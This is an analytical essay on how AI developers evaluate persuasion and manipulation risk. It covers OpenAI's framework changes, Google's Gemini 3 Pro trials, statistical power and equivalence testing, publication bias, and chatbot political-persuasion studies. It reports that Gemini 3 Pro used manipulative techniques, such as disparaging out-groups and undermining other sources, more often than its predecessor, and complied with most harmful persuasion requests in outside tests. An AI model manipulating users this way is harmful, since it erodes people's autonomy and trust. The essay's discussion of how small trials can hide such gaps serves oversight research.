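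In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion does not fit the criteria and calls the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI.

Persuasion most plausibly fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, since manipulation usually works slowly. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for leaving it out. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model's release, and that the risk is more ambiguous than help with a chemical or biological attack. Measuring small differences between models does take thousands of participants, but academic researchers and AISI have run trials of that size, and OpenAI could afford to do the same. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND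 Europe told Fortune that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. For each of the other three (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control), OpenAI describes three tiers of ability with examples. It gives none for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation before it.

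Monitoring can catch a real influence operation, which a trial with paid volunteers can't. But it doesn't show whether the operation changed its targets' minds or whether an older model would have worked just as well, and it only starts once people are using the model. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. Persuasion is outside that framework and the newer one has no tiers, so the company has no published level of persuasiveness that would delay a release.

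### Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and Google applied it to Gemini 3 Pro that November. A trial can measure one part of that threshold, the change in beliefs and behaviour. Google judges whether that change could lead to severe harm by modelling how people might misuse the ability.

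Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Some chatted with a model that was told to persuade them of a fixed position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards. Google found no significant difference between the two models. It reported that the results were not close to its alert threshold, but did not give the threshold's value. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold.

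Google doesn't make clear how many people talked to each model. It gives group sizes of 421 (chats) and 189 (flashcards) "for each model", but these add up to 610, the total for the whole study. Either the two models shared the 421 people, so about 210 talked to each (or fewer, if Google tested several versions), or each model had its own study of 610 people.

The table shows the smallest difference between the two models that a comparison could reliably have detected in each case. It assumes that 30% of people who talk to the older model do whatever counts as success, such as signing a petition. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n), and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times that.

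| People per model | Minimum detectable rise | Chance of detecting a true 5-point rise | 95% interval if both models score exactly 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 12 to 13 points | 19% | −9 to 9 points |
| 421 | 9 points | 34% | −6 to 6 points |

If Gemini 3 Pro had raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, persuading about a quarter more people than its predecessor, a trial with 210 people per model would have missed the increase more often than not. The trial would be slightly less sensitive if the starting rate were closer to 50%.

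Measures of belief may have been even less sensitive. In Google's later policy studies, only about 45% of participants started on the opposite side from the model and so could flip. If the Gemini 3 Pro trial used the same scoring, a group of 210 would include about 95 people who could flip, and the minimum detectable rise would be about 19 points. Google looked at several measures, and a tie on all of them would be more reassuring than a tie on one. But the same people supplied all the measures, so an unlucky sample would affect them together.

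### What an equivalence test would have required

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally effective and checks whether the data contradict that. Data from a small trial seldom do, so small trials tend to make models look equal. An equivalence test instead assumes that the models differ by at least some margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to contradict that. A small trial usually fails an equivalence test, even if the models are equally effective.

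To run an equivalence test, researchers first choose the margin, which should be the smallest difference that would matter. After the trial, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can call the models equivalent. They use a 90% interval instead of a 95% one because each end serves as a separate test with a 5% error rate.

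For a release decision, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that the new model manipulates better than the old one. The one-sided version of the test is called a non-inferiority test. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Here, "worse" means more manipulative, and the new model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

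For 80% power when the two models are in fact equal, the number of people needed is

n per model = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.84)²/Δ²,

where p is the success rate and Δ is the margin. The formula differs from the ordinary one only in having 1.645 instead of 1.96, because the test is one-sided. With a success rate of 30%, a margin of 10 points needs about 260 people per model, a margin of 5 points needs about 1,040, and a margin of 3 points needs about 2,900.

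The required sample sizes rise quickly if the new model is slightly more effective. If the margin is 5 points and the true difference is 2, the gap between them is only 3 points, so the trial again needs about 2,900 people per model.

By the same formula, 210 people per model are enough for a margin of about 11 points, and 421 are enough for about 8. If Google had chosen one of those margins in advance and Gemini 3 Pro had passed, the company could have said that the new model was more effective than the old one by at most that margin. That would have been more useful than "no significant difference", because readers could have compared the margin with the distance to the threshold.

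Choosing the margin is harder than doing the arithmetic. Google's threshold is in words, so it would have to decide how many extra people per hundred a model could win over before the model needed stronger safeguards. It would also have to compare every release with the same reference point. Otherwise, small gains could add up unnoticed, as they can with repeated findings of "no significant difference".

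### Google's case for its rating

Besides the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google based its rating on the more important claim that the results were far from the alert threshold, which it sets below the capability threshold. If the distance was large, the size of the trial hardly matters. Suppose that Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards by 15 percentage points, with 210 people in the chats and 189 in the control group. The standard error would be about 5 points, and the confidence interval would run from about 6 to 24. The model would be safely below an alert threshold of 40 points, but the trial could not show whether it was below a threshold of 20. Readers can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, although Google can.

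Google also builds a safety margin into its decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and threat modelling. It has followed its rule of applying safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive. At first, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis convinced Google that the model had not, but the company still kept safeguards in that area for Gemini 3 Pro.

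Google's handling of attempted manipulation is less convincing. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate. Google wrote that it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, but it measured effectiveness with the same comparison between the two models, which could have missed a substantial rise. Google does have a reason to care more about success than attempts, because its threshold concerns misuse, where a person tells the model to manipulate. The model's behavior without such instructions therefore matters less.

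Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro's willingness to attempt persuasion gave mixed results. Google reported that testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. In the tests by Kowal and colleagues, it complied with almost all harmful requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets of tests used different prompts and different definitions of harm.

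### Nine larger studies of the same model

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a much larger set of trials of Gemini 3 Pro and a fuller account of the methods behind the November rating. The nine studies, with 10,101 participants, covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). About a third of participants read flip cards. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal, and for half of them the model also had instructions to manipulate.

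In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a national policy, and participants could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask for professional advice and stake extra bonus money on their choice. The health studies offered participants two invented supplements, and they could ask to consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

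The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome after reading the cards and after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate them. The shares are calculated from the researchers' counts. A belief counts as strengthened if the person's rating moved at least halfway from where it started to the end of the scale they already leaned towards. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

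| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47% → 56%* | 17% → 49%* | 58% → 59% |
| Flipped belief | 31% → 49%* | 35% → 65%* | 46% → 55%* |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 34% → 40%* | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Gave up or staked money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62%* | 10% → 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. For strengthened beliefs, the odds ratios are 4.76, 1.46 and 1.04. They differ mainly because the finance cards strengthened few people's beliefs and the health cards strengthened many. The share of people whose beliefs strengthened after talking to the model was similar in all three subjects, at 49%, 56% and 59%. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first by both odds ratio and share of people, so the cards don't fully explain the ranking. Still, a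 developer who used an odds ratio as a threshold could change a model's rating by rewriting the cards.

The model changed people's actions less than their beliefs. In the policy studies, talking to the model added about 18 percentage points to the share of people whose beliefs flipped, but 7 points to petition signing and less than 3 to donations. Google's threshold refers to both beliefs and behaviour, so a rating could depend heavily on which the company emphasizes.

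The counts also show that two non-significant differences can mean different things. In the policy studies, 49% of people flipped their beliefs when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 46% when it had only a hidden goal. For donations, the figures were 14.7% and 14.6%. Neither difference was significant. The 90% interval for the difference in donations runs from about −2.3 to 2.5 points, so the two sets of instructions would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The interval for flipped beliefs runs from about −1.5 to 9 points, so they would fail the same test. On this evidence, instructions to manipulate made almost no difference to donations but may have helped the model change people's minds.

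The nine studies don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they tested only the newer model. Google could have answered that question with fewer people. If about half of those who start on the opposite side switch, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points needs about 1,240 people who start on that side for each model. They make up about 45% of participants, so Google would have needed to recruit about 2,800 people per model, or 5,600 in total, a little over half the number who took part in the nine studies.

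### India and the other two countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to sign petitions, ask for advice and give up money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 tests that Akbulut and colleagues list. Their text gives 9 of 14, but four outcomes in three subjects make only 12. The researchers conclude that results from one country may not hold in another.

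That is a sensible warning, but these tests are weak evidence for it. The researchers combined the experimental conditions before comparing countries, so the tests pick up any difference in how readily people sign, donate or change their answers. If people in one country sign more petitions whatever they have just read, that country will differ from the others even if the model has no effect there. To show that the model works better in one country, researchers would need to compare its advantage over the cards between countries. Detecting that interaction takes many more participants. Until someone runs that test, it is uncertain whether a rating based on British participants, like the one in November 2025, applies to people elsewhere.

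### Counting manipulative techniques

Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of manipulative responses in the policy chats from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not significantly raise success. People tended to move further towards the model's position when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information, but not when it appealed to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for multiple testing, so some may be due to chance.

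Errors in the counts may explain part of the weak link between techniques and success. The language model that counted the techniques was right on about 95% of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult cases. Random errors like these make a real correlation look smaller, so frequent manipulation could matter more than the results suggest.

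The counts also depend heavily on whether the users are real or simulated. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with language models simulating users, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal. Both rates are more than twice as high as with real people. Google used both simulated users and real conversations to measure propensity for the Gemini 3 Pro rating. Simulations are cheap enough to repeat for every new model and may help detect changes between versions, but these results suggest that they greatly overstate how often real users would encounter manipulation.

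## Why do persuasion effects shrink when they are tested again?

Persuasion effects tend to shrink on a second test because people mostly hear about a first test when its result was large. Any trial's estimate is the true effect plus some luck, and the trials with large estimates tend to be those where luck pushed the estimate up. A repeat trial has only average luck, so its estimate usually falls back towards the true effect. How far it falls depends mainly on the size of the first trial, and researchers can calculate the expected fall.

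### How a significance filter inflates an estimate

Suppose a new model is 2 points more persuasive than the old one on a 0–100 scale, and a trial compares them with a standard error of 2 points. Such a trial has about 130 people per group, given the spread of opinion assumed earlier and adjustment for first ratings. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points from zero, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.96 times the true difference.

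Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average inflation of significant results the exaggeration ratio. Calculating it starts with power, the chance of getting a significant result. The true effect is one standard error above zero, so the estimate must be at least 0.96 standard errors above the true effect to be significant in the right direction, which has a 16.9% chance of happening. Adding the 0.2% chance of a significant result in the wrong direction gives a power of 17%.

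The average of the estimates that reach significance in the right direction is

δ + s × φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − δ/s.

Here δ is the true effect, s is the standard error, and c is how many standard errors the significance threshold lies above the true effect. φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of the area under the curve beyond c. With c = 0.96, these are 0.252 and 0.169, so the average significant estimate is 2 + 2 × 0.252/0.169 = 5.0 points. Dividing by the true effect of 2 points gives an exaggeration ratio of 2.5. Significant results in the wrong direction are too rare to change this ratio much.

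The table repeats the calculation for larger trials of the same 2-point gap.

| People per group | Standard error | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | 17% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,030 | 0.7 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 2,100 | 0.5 | 98% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Statistically significant estimates overstate the true effect by about 12% on average when a study has 80% power. With 98% power they overstate it by only about 1%, because nearly every estimate is significant.

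Gelman and Carlin examine a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Voting intentions move little during US presidential campaigns, so they treat 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, and statistically significant estimates would average 9.7 times the true size, with about one in four pointing in the wrong direction.

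An inflated estimate can also make the next trial too small. If researchers plan a follow-up with 80% power to detect the 5-point gap estimated in the small trial, they will recruit about 165 people per group. If the true gap is 2 points, the follow-up has only about 20% power. It will probably find no significant effect, and if it does find one, the estimate will again be far too large.

A study that Kohavi and colleagues criticize reported that rounded buttons increased clicks by 55%, but it had only 919 visits, so a rise smaller than roughly 50% could not have been statistically significant. Kohavi and colleagues ran three new tests with about 2 to 3 million users each. They estimated rises of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which was significant.

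The exaggeration ratio has critics. It depends on a guess about the true effect, which must come from evidence outside the trial. Error Statistics' *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) accepts that an estimate is exaggerated if there is good evidence that the truth is smaller, but objects to describing this as reasoning from the test's power. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use the calculations himself, because he prefers not to summarize results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommended them forcefully. The arithmetic is not in dispute. The ratio is most useful when calculated for a range of plausible true effects, and it applies only when the results people see have been selected for significance. If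 researchers report every trial regardless of its result, the estimates are right on average, no matter how small the trials are.

### Results that stay in the drawer

Publication bias is hard to measure because researchers rarely see unpublished results. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) avoided this problem by using the archive of an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. The programme reviews each proposal and requires adequate statistical power. Its archive lists every experiment it ran, including those that led to no publication.

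One study traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Researchers had published about 60% of those with strong results, where the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, but only 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the unpublished ones never reached a journal. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published.

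Franco and colleagues also classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought such results were unpublishable. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples that were easier to recruit. In those two cases, the significance filter kept the larger, better experiment out of the literature while the smaller one was published.

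These publication rates can be used to estimate how much published trials exaggerate an effect. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of the 2-point gap with 130 people per group, and publish 60% of the significant results and 20% of the rest. About 27 trials are published, 10 of them significant, and the average estimate across all 27 is 2.7 points. With 1,030 people per group and the same publication rates, the average would be about 2.2 points. Larger trials therefore reduce the exaggeration even if researchers' publication habits don't change.

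### Flexible analysis

Even if every trial is published, a study can overestimate an effect if researchers try several analyses of the same data and report the one with the clearest result. After collecting data, they have to decide whom to exclude, which outcome to emphasize and what to adjust for, and many of these choices are defensible.

Suppose a trial has five measures of opinion, that the true effect on each is 2 points, and that each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the largest of the five estimates averages

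2 + 2 × 1.16 × √0.5 = 3.6 points.

The 1.16 is the average value of the largest of five independent draws from a standard bell curve, and √0.5 adjusts for the correlation. A researcher who reports only the best measure would nearly double the reported effect on average, without inventing any data.

AI trials give researchers extra choices. Kelly and colleagues list the model's specification, the prompts and the preparation of the data among decisions that readers often can't see. A developer has good reason to look for the most persuasive prompt, as a determined user would, but the trial used to select that prompt tends to overestimate its effect. If four prompts are equally persuasive and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 2 points too high on average. Testing the selected prompt again on new participants removes this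 error.

Readers often can't check such choices afterwards. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. The difficult part was reconstructing the exclusions and variables that came before the final analysis. Outsiders would therefore struggle to find out whether the original researchers chose them to get a larger effect.

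### The same kind of trial with and without the filter

A nudge is a mild form of persuasion that makes a small change to how a choice is presented, such as adding a reminder or simplifying a letter, while leaving people free to choose and barely altering the cost. Two US government teams kept records of all their nudge trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. On average, the nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, while those in the government trials raised it by 1.4 points.

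In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median treatment group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government trials, giving minimum detectable effects of 6.3 and 0.8 points. If a nudge's true effect were 1.4 points, a trial with a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points would reach significance only about one time in ten. The significant estimates would average between 5 and 6 points in absolute size. Selecting only significant results from small trials could therefore produce most of an 8.7-point average from a true effect of 1.4 points.

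The academic results show signs of selective publication. Papers whose strongest result was just past the significance threshold were over four times as common as papers whose strongest result fell just short. The government trials showed no such difference. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics wrote up and published only about 10% of trials without significant results. Correcting for this lowers the average effect in the academic trials to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

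The nudges also differed. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. In 2020 DellaVigna and Linos wrote that publication bias, made worse by low power, could account for the whole gap. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias and most of the rest to the type of nudge.

Errors in the academic sample also explain part of the gap. Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) traced the three largest effects to one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket, which used the previous week's sales as its control instead of a randomly assigned group. DellaVigna and Linos responded by rechecking the larger half of the academic effects. After they dropped the problematic studies, the academic average fell to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure.

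Experts who know the published studies may come to expect effects as large as the published ones. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4 points. People who worked on nudges professionally gave a median of 1.95, much closer to the true average. A panel judging how persuasive a new AI model is likely to be could also overestimate if its members have read mainly the most striking papers.

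### The dispute over the average nudge

Where no complete record exists, researchers must estimate how many results are missing. Their estimates can differ a lot, as a 2022 dispute over nudges showed. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. They estimated that the average would be 0.31 if publication bias were moderate and 0.08 if it were severe, but they presented the uncorrected figure as their main result.

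Two groups replied with corrections of their own.

| Analysis | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |

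Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged across several statistical models of how results go missing. In their main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not the average effect was zero. The "no evidence" in the title therefore means little evidence either way, not evidence of no effect. When they used only the most precise estimates, the data slightly favoured an effect. Both analyses are compatible with a small average benefit.

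Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, put more weight on the variation between nudges. Even assuming severe publication bias, Mertens and colleagues' own model implied that 95% of true effects lay within 1 standard deviation of the 0.08 average. Some nudges might therefore work very well and others backfire, although Szaszi and colleagues note that uneven publication bias could have created much of this apparent spread.

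Researchers still disagree about nudging. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, with the harmful results hidden. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little, and a minority work well. We can't tell which is true from the published estimates alone.

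That is a good objection to treating zero as an established result. Replication Index is less convincing when it stresses that the positive effects still average 0.44 in one of the correction models. A wide spread of effects can produce a high average among the positive ones even when the overall average is zero. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average 0.4, but someone choosing a nudge would not know in advance whether its effect would be positive.

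The government trials are a useful check because they don't depend on guesses about missing results. A rise of 1.4 percentage points from the control groups' average of 17.2% is about 0.04 standard deviations. That is close to the corrected averages and a tenth of the original headline figure, although the government trials left out changes to default options, which tend to work better. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that also found a small positive average before correction and an average indistinguishable from zero afterwards.

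### Political persuasion before chatbots

The best-known persuasion result to be discredited appears to have rested on fabricated data, rather than being inflated by a significance filter. In December 2014, *Science* published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which reported that one conversation with a gay canvasser produced a lasting rise in support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to build on the study and, together with Peter Aronow, found that its survey data closely resembled an altered copy of an existing national dataset. LaCour, who had supplied the data, did not produce the original files, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2015 with Green's agreement.

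Broockman and Kalla then ran a real canvassing experiment on prejudice against transgender people. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reported that conversations of about ten minutes with 501 voters in Florida reduced prejudice for at least three months. The original claim about canvassing therefore had some truth in it, although the original evidence was worthless. Other researchers exposed the first study by examining its data and trying to run something similar, which a power calculation could not have done.

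Changing votes is harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The nine new experiments increased the statistical evidence about personal contact tenfold because the earlier ones had provided so little. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when they contacted them long before the election and researchers measured opinion immediately, but those effects faded. OpenAI found that effects also faded within a week in its voice trial of GPT-4o.

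In *The small effects of political advertising are small…* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested whether small effects in the field hide large effects on particular people or from particular messages. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people with 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point out of 100. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and positive advertisements.

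Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots typically moved opinions on policy issues by about 10 points, roughly eight times as much as the advertisements in the older trials moved opinions of presidential candidates. Their samples were too large for luck to explain that difference. Part of it probably arises because most voters already have firm views about presidential candidates, and because a 30-second advertisement demands much less attention than a nine-minute conversation about a policy. The older results therefore don't reliably predict how far a chatbot can move a policy rating in a survey, but they are a good reason to doubt that the same chatbot would move votes by 10 points.

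### Half of published findings replicate

Shrinkage is common across the social sciences. The largest test so far appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, as part of a programme involving 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). That study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49% of the repeats found a significant effect with the original pattern, and another 10% found a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

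The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to a fall from about 0.52 to 0.20 standard deviations in a trial with two equal groups. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the researchers chose only positive results to retest. Only 15 of the 164 papers came from political science, too few to tell whether that field does better or worse than the others.

A repeat can fail to detect an effect that is real. The median repeat had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, but most of the original estimates were too large. A study with 99.6% power for a correlation of 0.25 has only about 44% power for a correlation of 0.10, so some of the failed repeats probably missed real but smaller effects. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for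 a firm verdict. Methods that combine each pair and correct for bias gave estimates much closer to the repeat than to the original. Depending on the method, between 59% and 81% of the pairs still showed a significant effect.

### What carries over to AI trials

The significance filter exaggerates effects very little in the largest AI trials. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the benefit from personalization at 0.43 points, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the filter would exaggerate a true benefit of that size by only about 1% on average in a trial like theirs. In a trial with a standard error of 1.5, an estimated benefit would be significant only if it was at least 2.9 points, nearly seven times their estimate. Smaller AI trials can therefore still exaggerate the difference between two models or two prompts.

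Preregistration, now common in AI persuasion research, also helps. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before they see the data, which leaves less room to change them afterwards. As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the academic nudge trials in their sample had been preregistered. But researchers still have room for choice if the plan is vague, and they can leave the result unpublished even if the plan is precise. The government nudge record was reliable because the teams documented every trial, whatever the result.

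The direction of the bias may depend on who runs the trial. If academics and developers follow their interests, academic papers will tend to overstate the danger and company reports to understate it. An academic gains more from showing that a chatbot is alarmingly persuasive than from showing that it isn't, while a developer about to release a model would rather find that it is no more persuasive than the last one.

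Franco and colleagues' archive and the nudge trials provide good evidence from other fields for the academic half of this argument. The route to publication seems to matter more than who does the research. Government nudge trials with direct academic involvement had an average effect of 1.0 point, no larger than the other government trials. But significant results were over-represented among the 16 government trials written up as academic papers.

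There is much less evidence about whether developers leave trials unpublished. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of their persuasion trials, so nobody can count the missing ones as Franco and colleagues did. Some of the results they have published are not reassuring. Anthropic described its model as roughly as persuasive as human writers, and Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor. Companies may have held back worse results, but that remains a suspicion.

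A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one without hiding anything, because a small trial will usually miss a modest gap. With 130 people per group, the trials that fail to detect a true gap of 2 points estimate it at 1.4 points on average, so reporting only those trials would understate the gap by about 30%. If the developer reports only "no significant difference", readers don't see the estimated gap at all.

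## Which findings about AI persuasion have been repeated?

Researchers have repeatedly found that talking with a chatbot can shift political opinions, at least immediately afterward and among people who agree to take part. Results for four other well-known claims are more mixed. Personalizing arguments adds much less persuasive effect than small early studies suggested. Models now persuade better in text conversations than paid human persuaders, including champion debaters, apparently because they write so much so quickly. Larger models persuade somewhat better than smaller ones, but training can matter more than size. Talking with a chatbot has also repeatedly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although the same few researchers ran most of those trials.

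### Exact repetitions and retired models

An exact repetition tests new people with the same model, instructions, questions and analysis. If the second estimate is much smaller, luck or selective reporting probably inflated the first. A new study of the same question changes something, such as the country, the topic or the model. If its result agrees with the first, the finding holds more widely, but if it doesn't, the reason could be luck or the change in design.

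Exact repetitions are rare in AI persuasion research, partly because most trials use models that run only on the developer's computers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gives the exact version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used, dated 22 October 2024. Anthropic has since retired that version, and outsiders have no copy to run, so they can repeat the experiment only with a different model, such as a newer Claude.

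A repeat trial also needs to use the same version of the model. In the large UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3 points. If one team had tested the newer version and another had repeated the trial with the older one, the effect would have seemed to shrink by a quarter. A reader who knew only that both teams used "GPT-4o" might have blamed publication bias.

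Some experiments can still be repeated. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as Llama and DeepSeek v3, so researchers can keep a copy. Researchers can also show a saved static message to new readers after the model that wrote it is no longer available. They can't reuse a conversation this way, because each reply depends on what the participant has just written. Almost all the later tests described here are therefore new studies of the same question.

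### Conversations shift political opinions

The UK study, published in *Science* in 2025, is the largest test of this claim. A typical chatbot moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100, and the three experiments covered 707 political issues, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of topic. Hackenburg and colleagues also found twice that a conversation moved opinions more than a static message from the same model. The gap was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and, in a later experiment, 3.6 points for GPT-4.5.

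Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), tested support for candidates instead of policies. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

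Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both of those studies, so tests by other teams are especially useful. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, conversations with four models raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points (95% interval 18.5 to 22.1). A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points (11.0 to 16.0). These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

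The comparison with advertising is weaker on the other issue, the minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots, a lead of 7.7 points. Without the adjustment, the video's effect was 9.7 points and the chatbots' lead was 3.9, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7.3.

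That earlier experiment found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have overtaken advertisements. This is plausible, but the new trial didn't include Claude 3.5, so some of the change could come from differences between the experiments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open persuasion with a more realistic kind. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for everyday tasks. After eight weeks with an ordinary version, one group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). On a 100-point scale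 with the standard deviation of 27 used earlier, this shift would be about 10 points, which matches the UK result.

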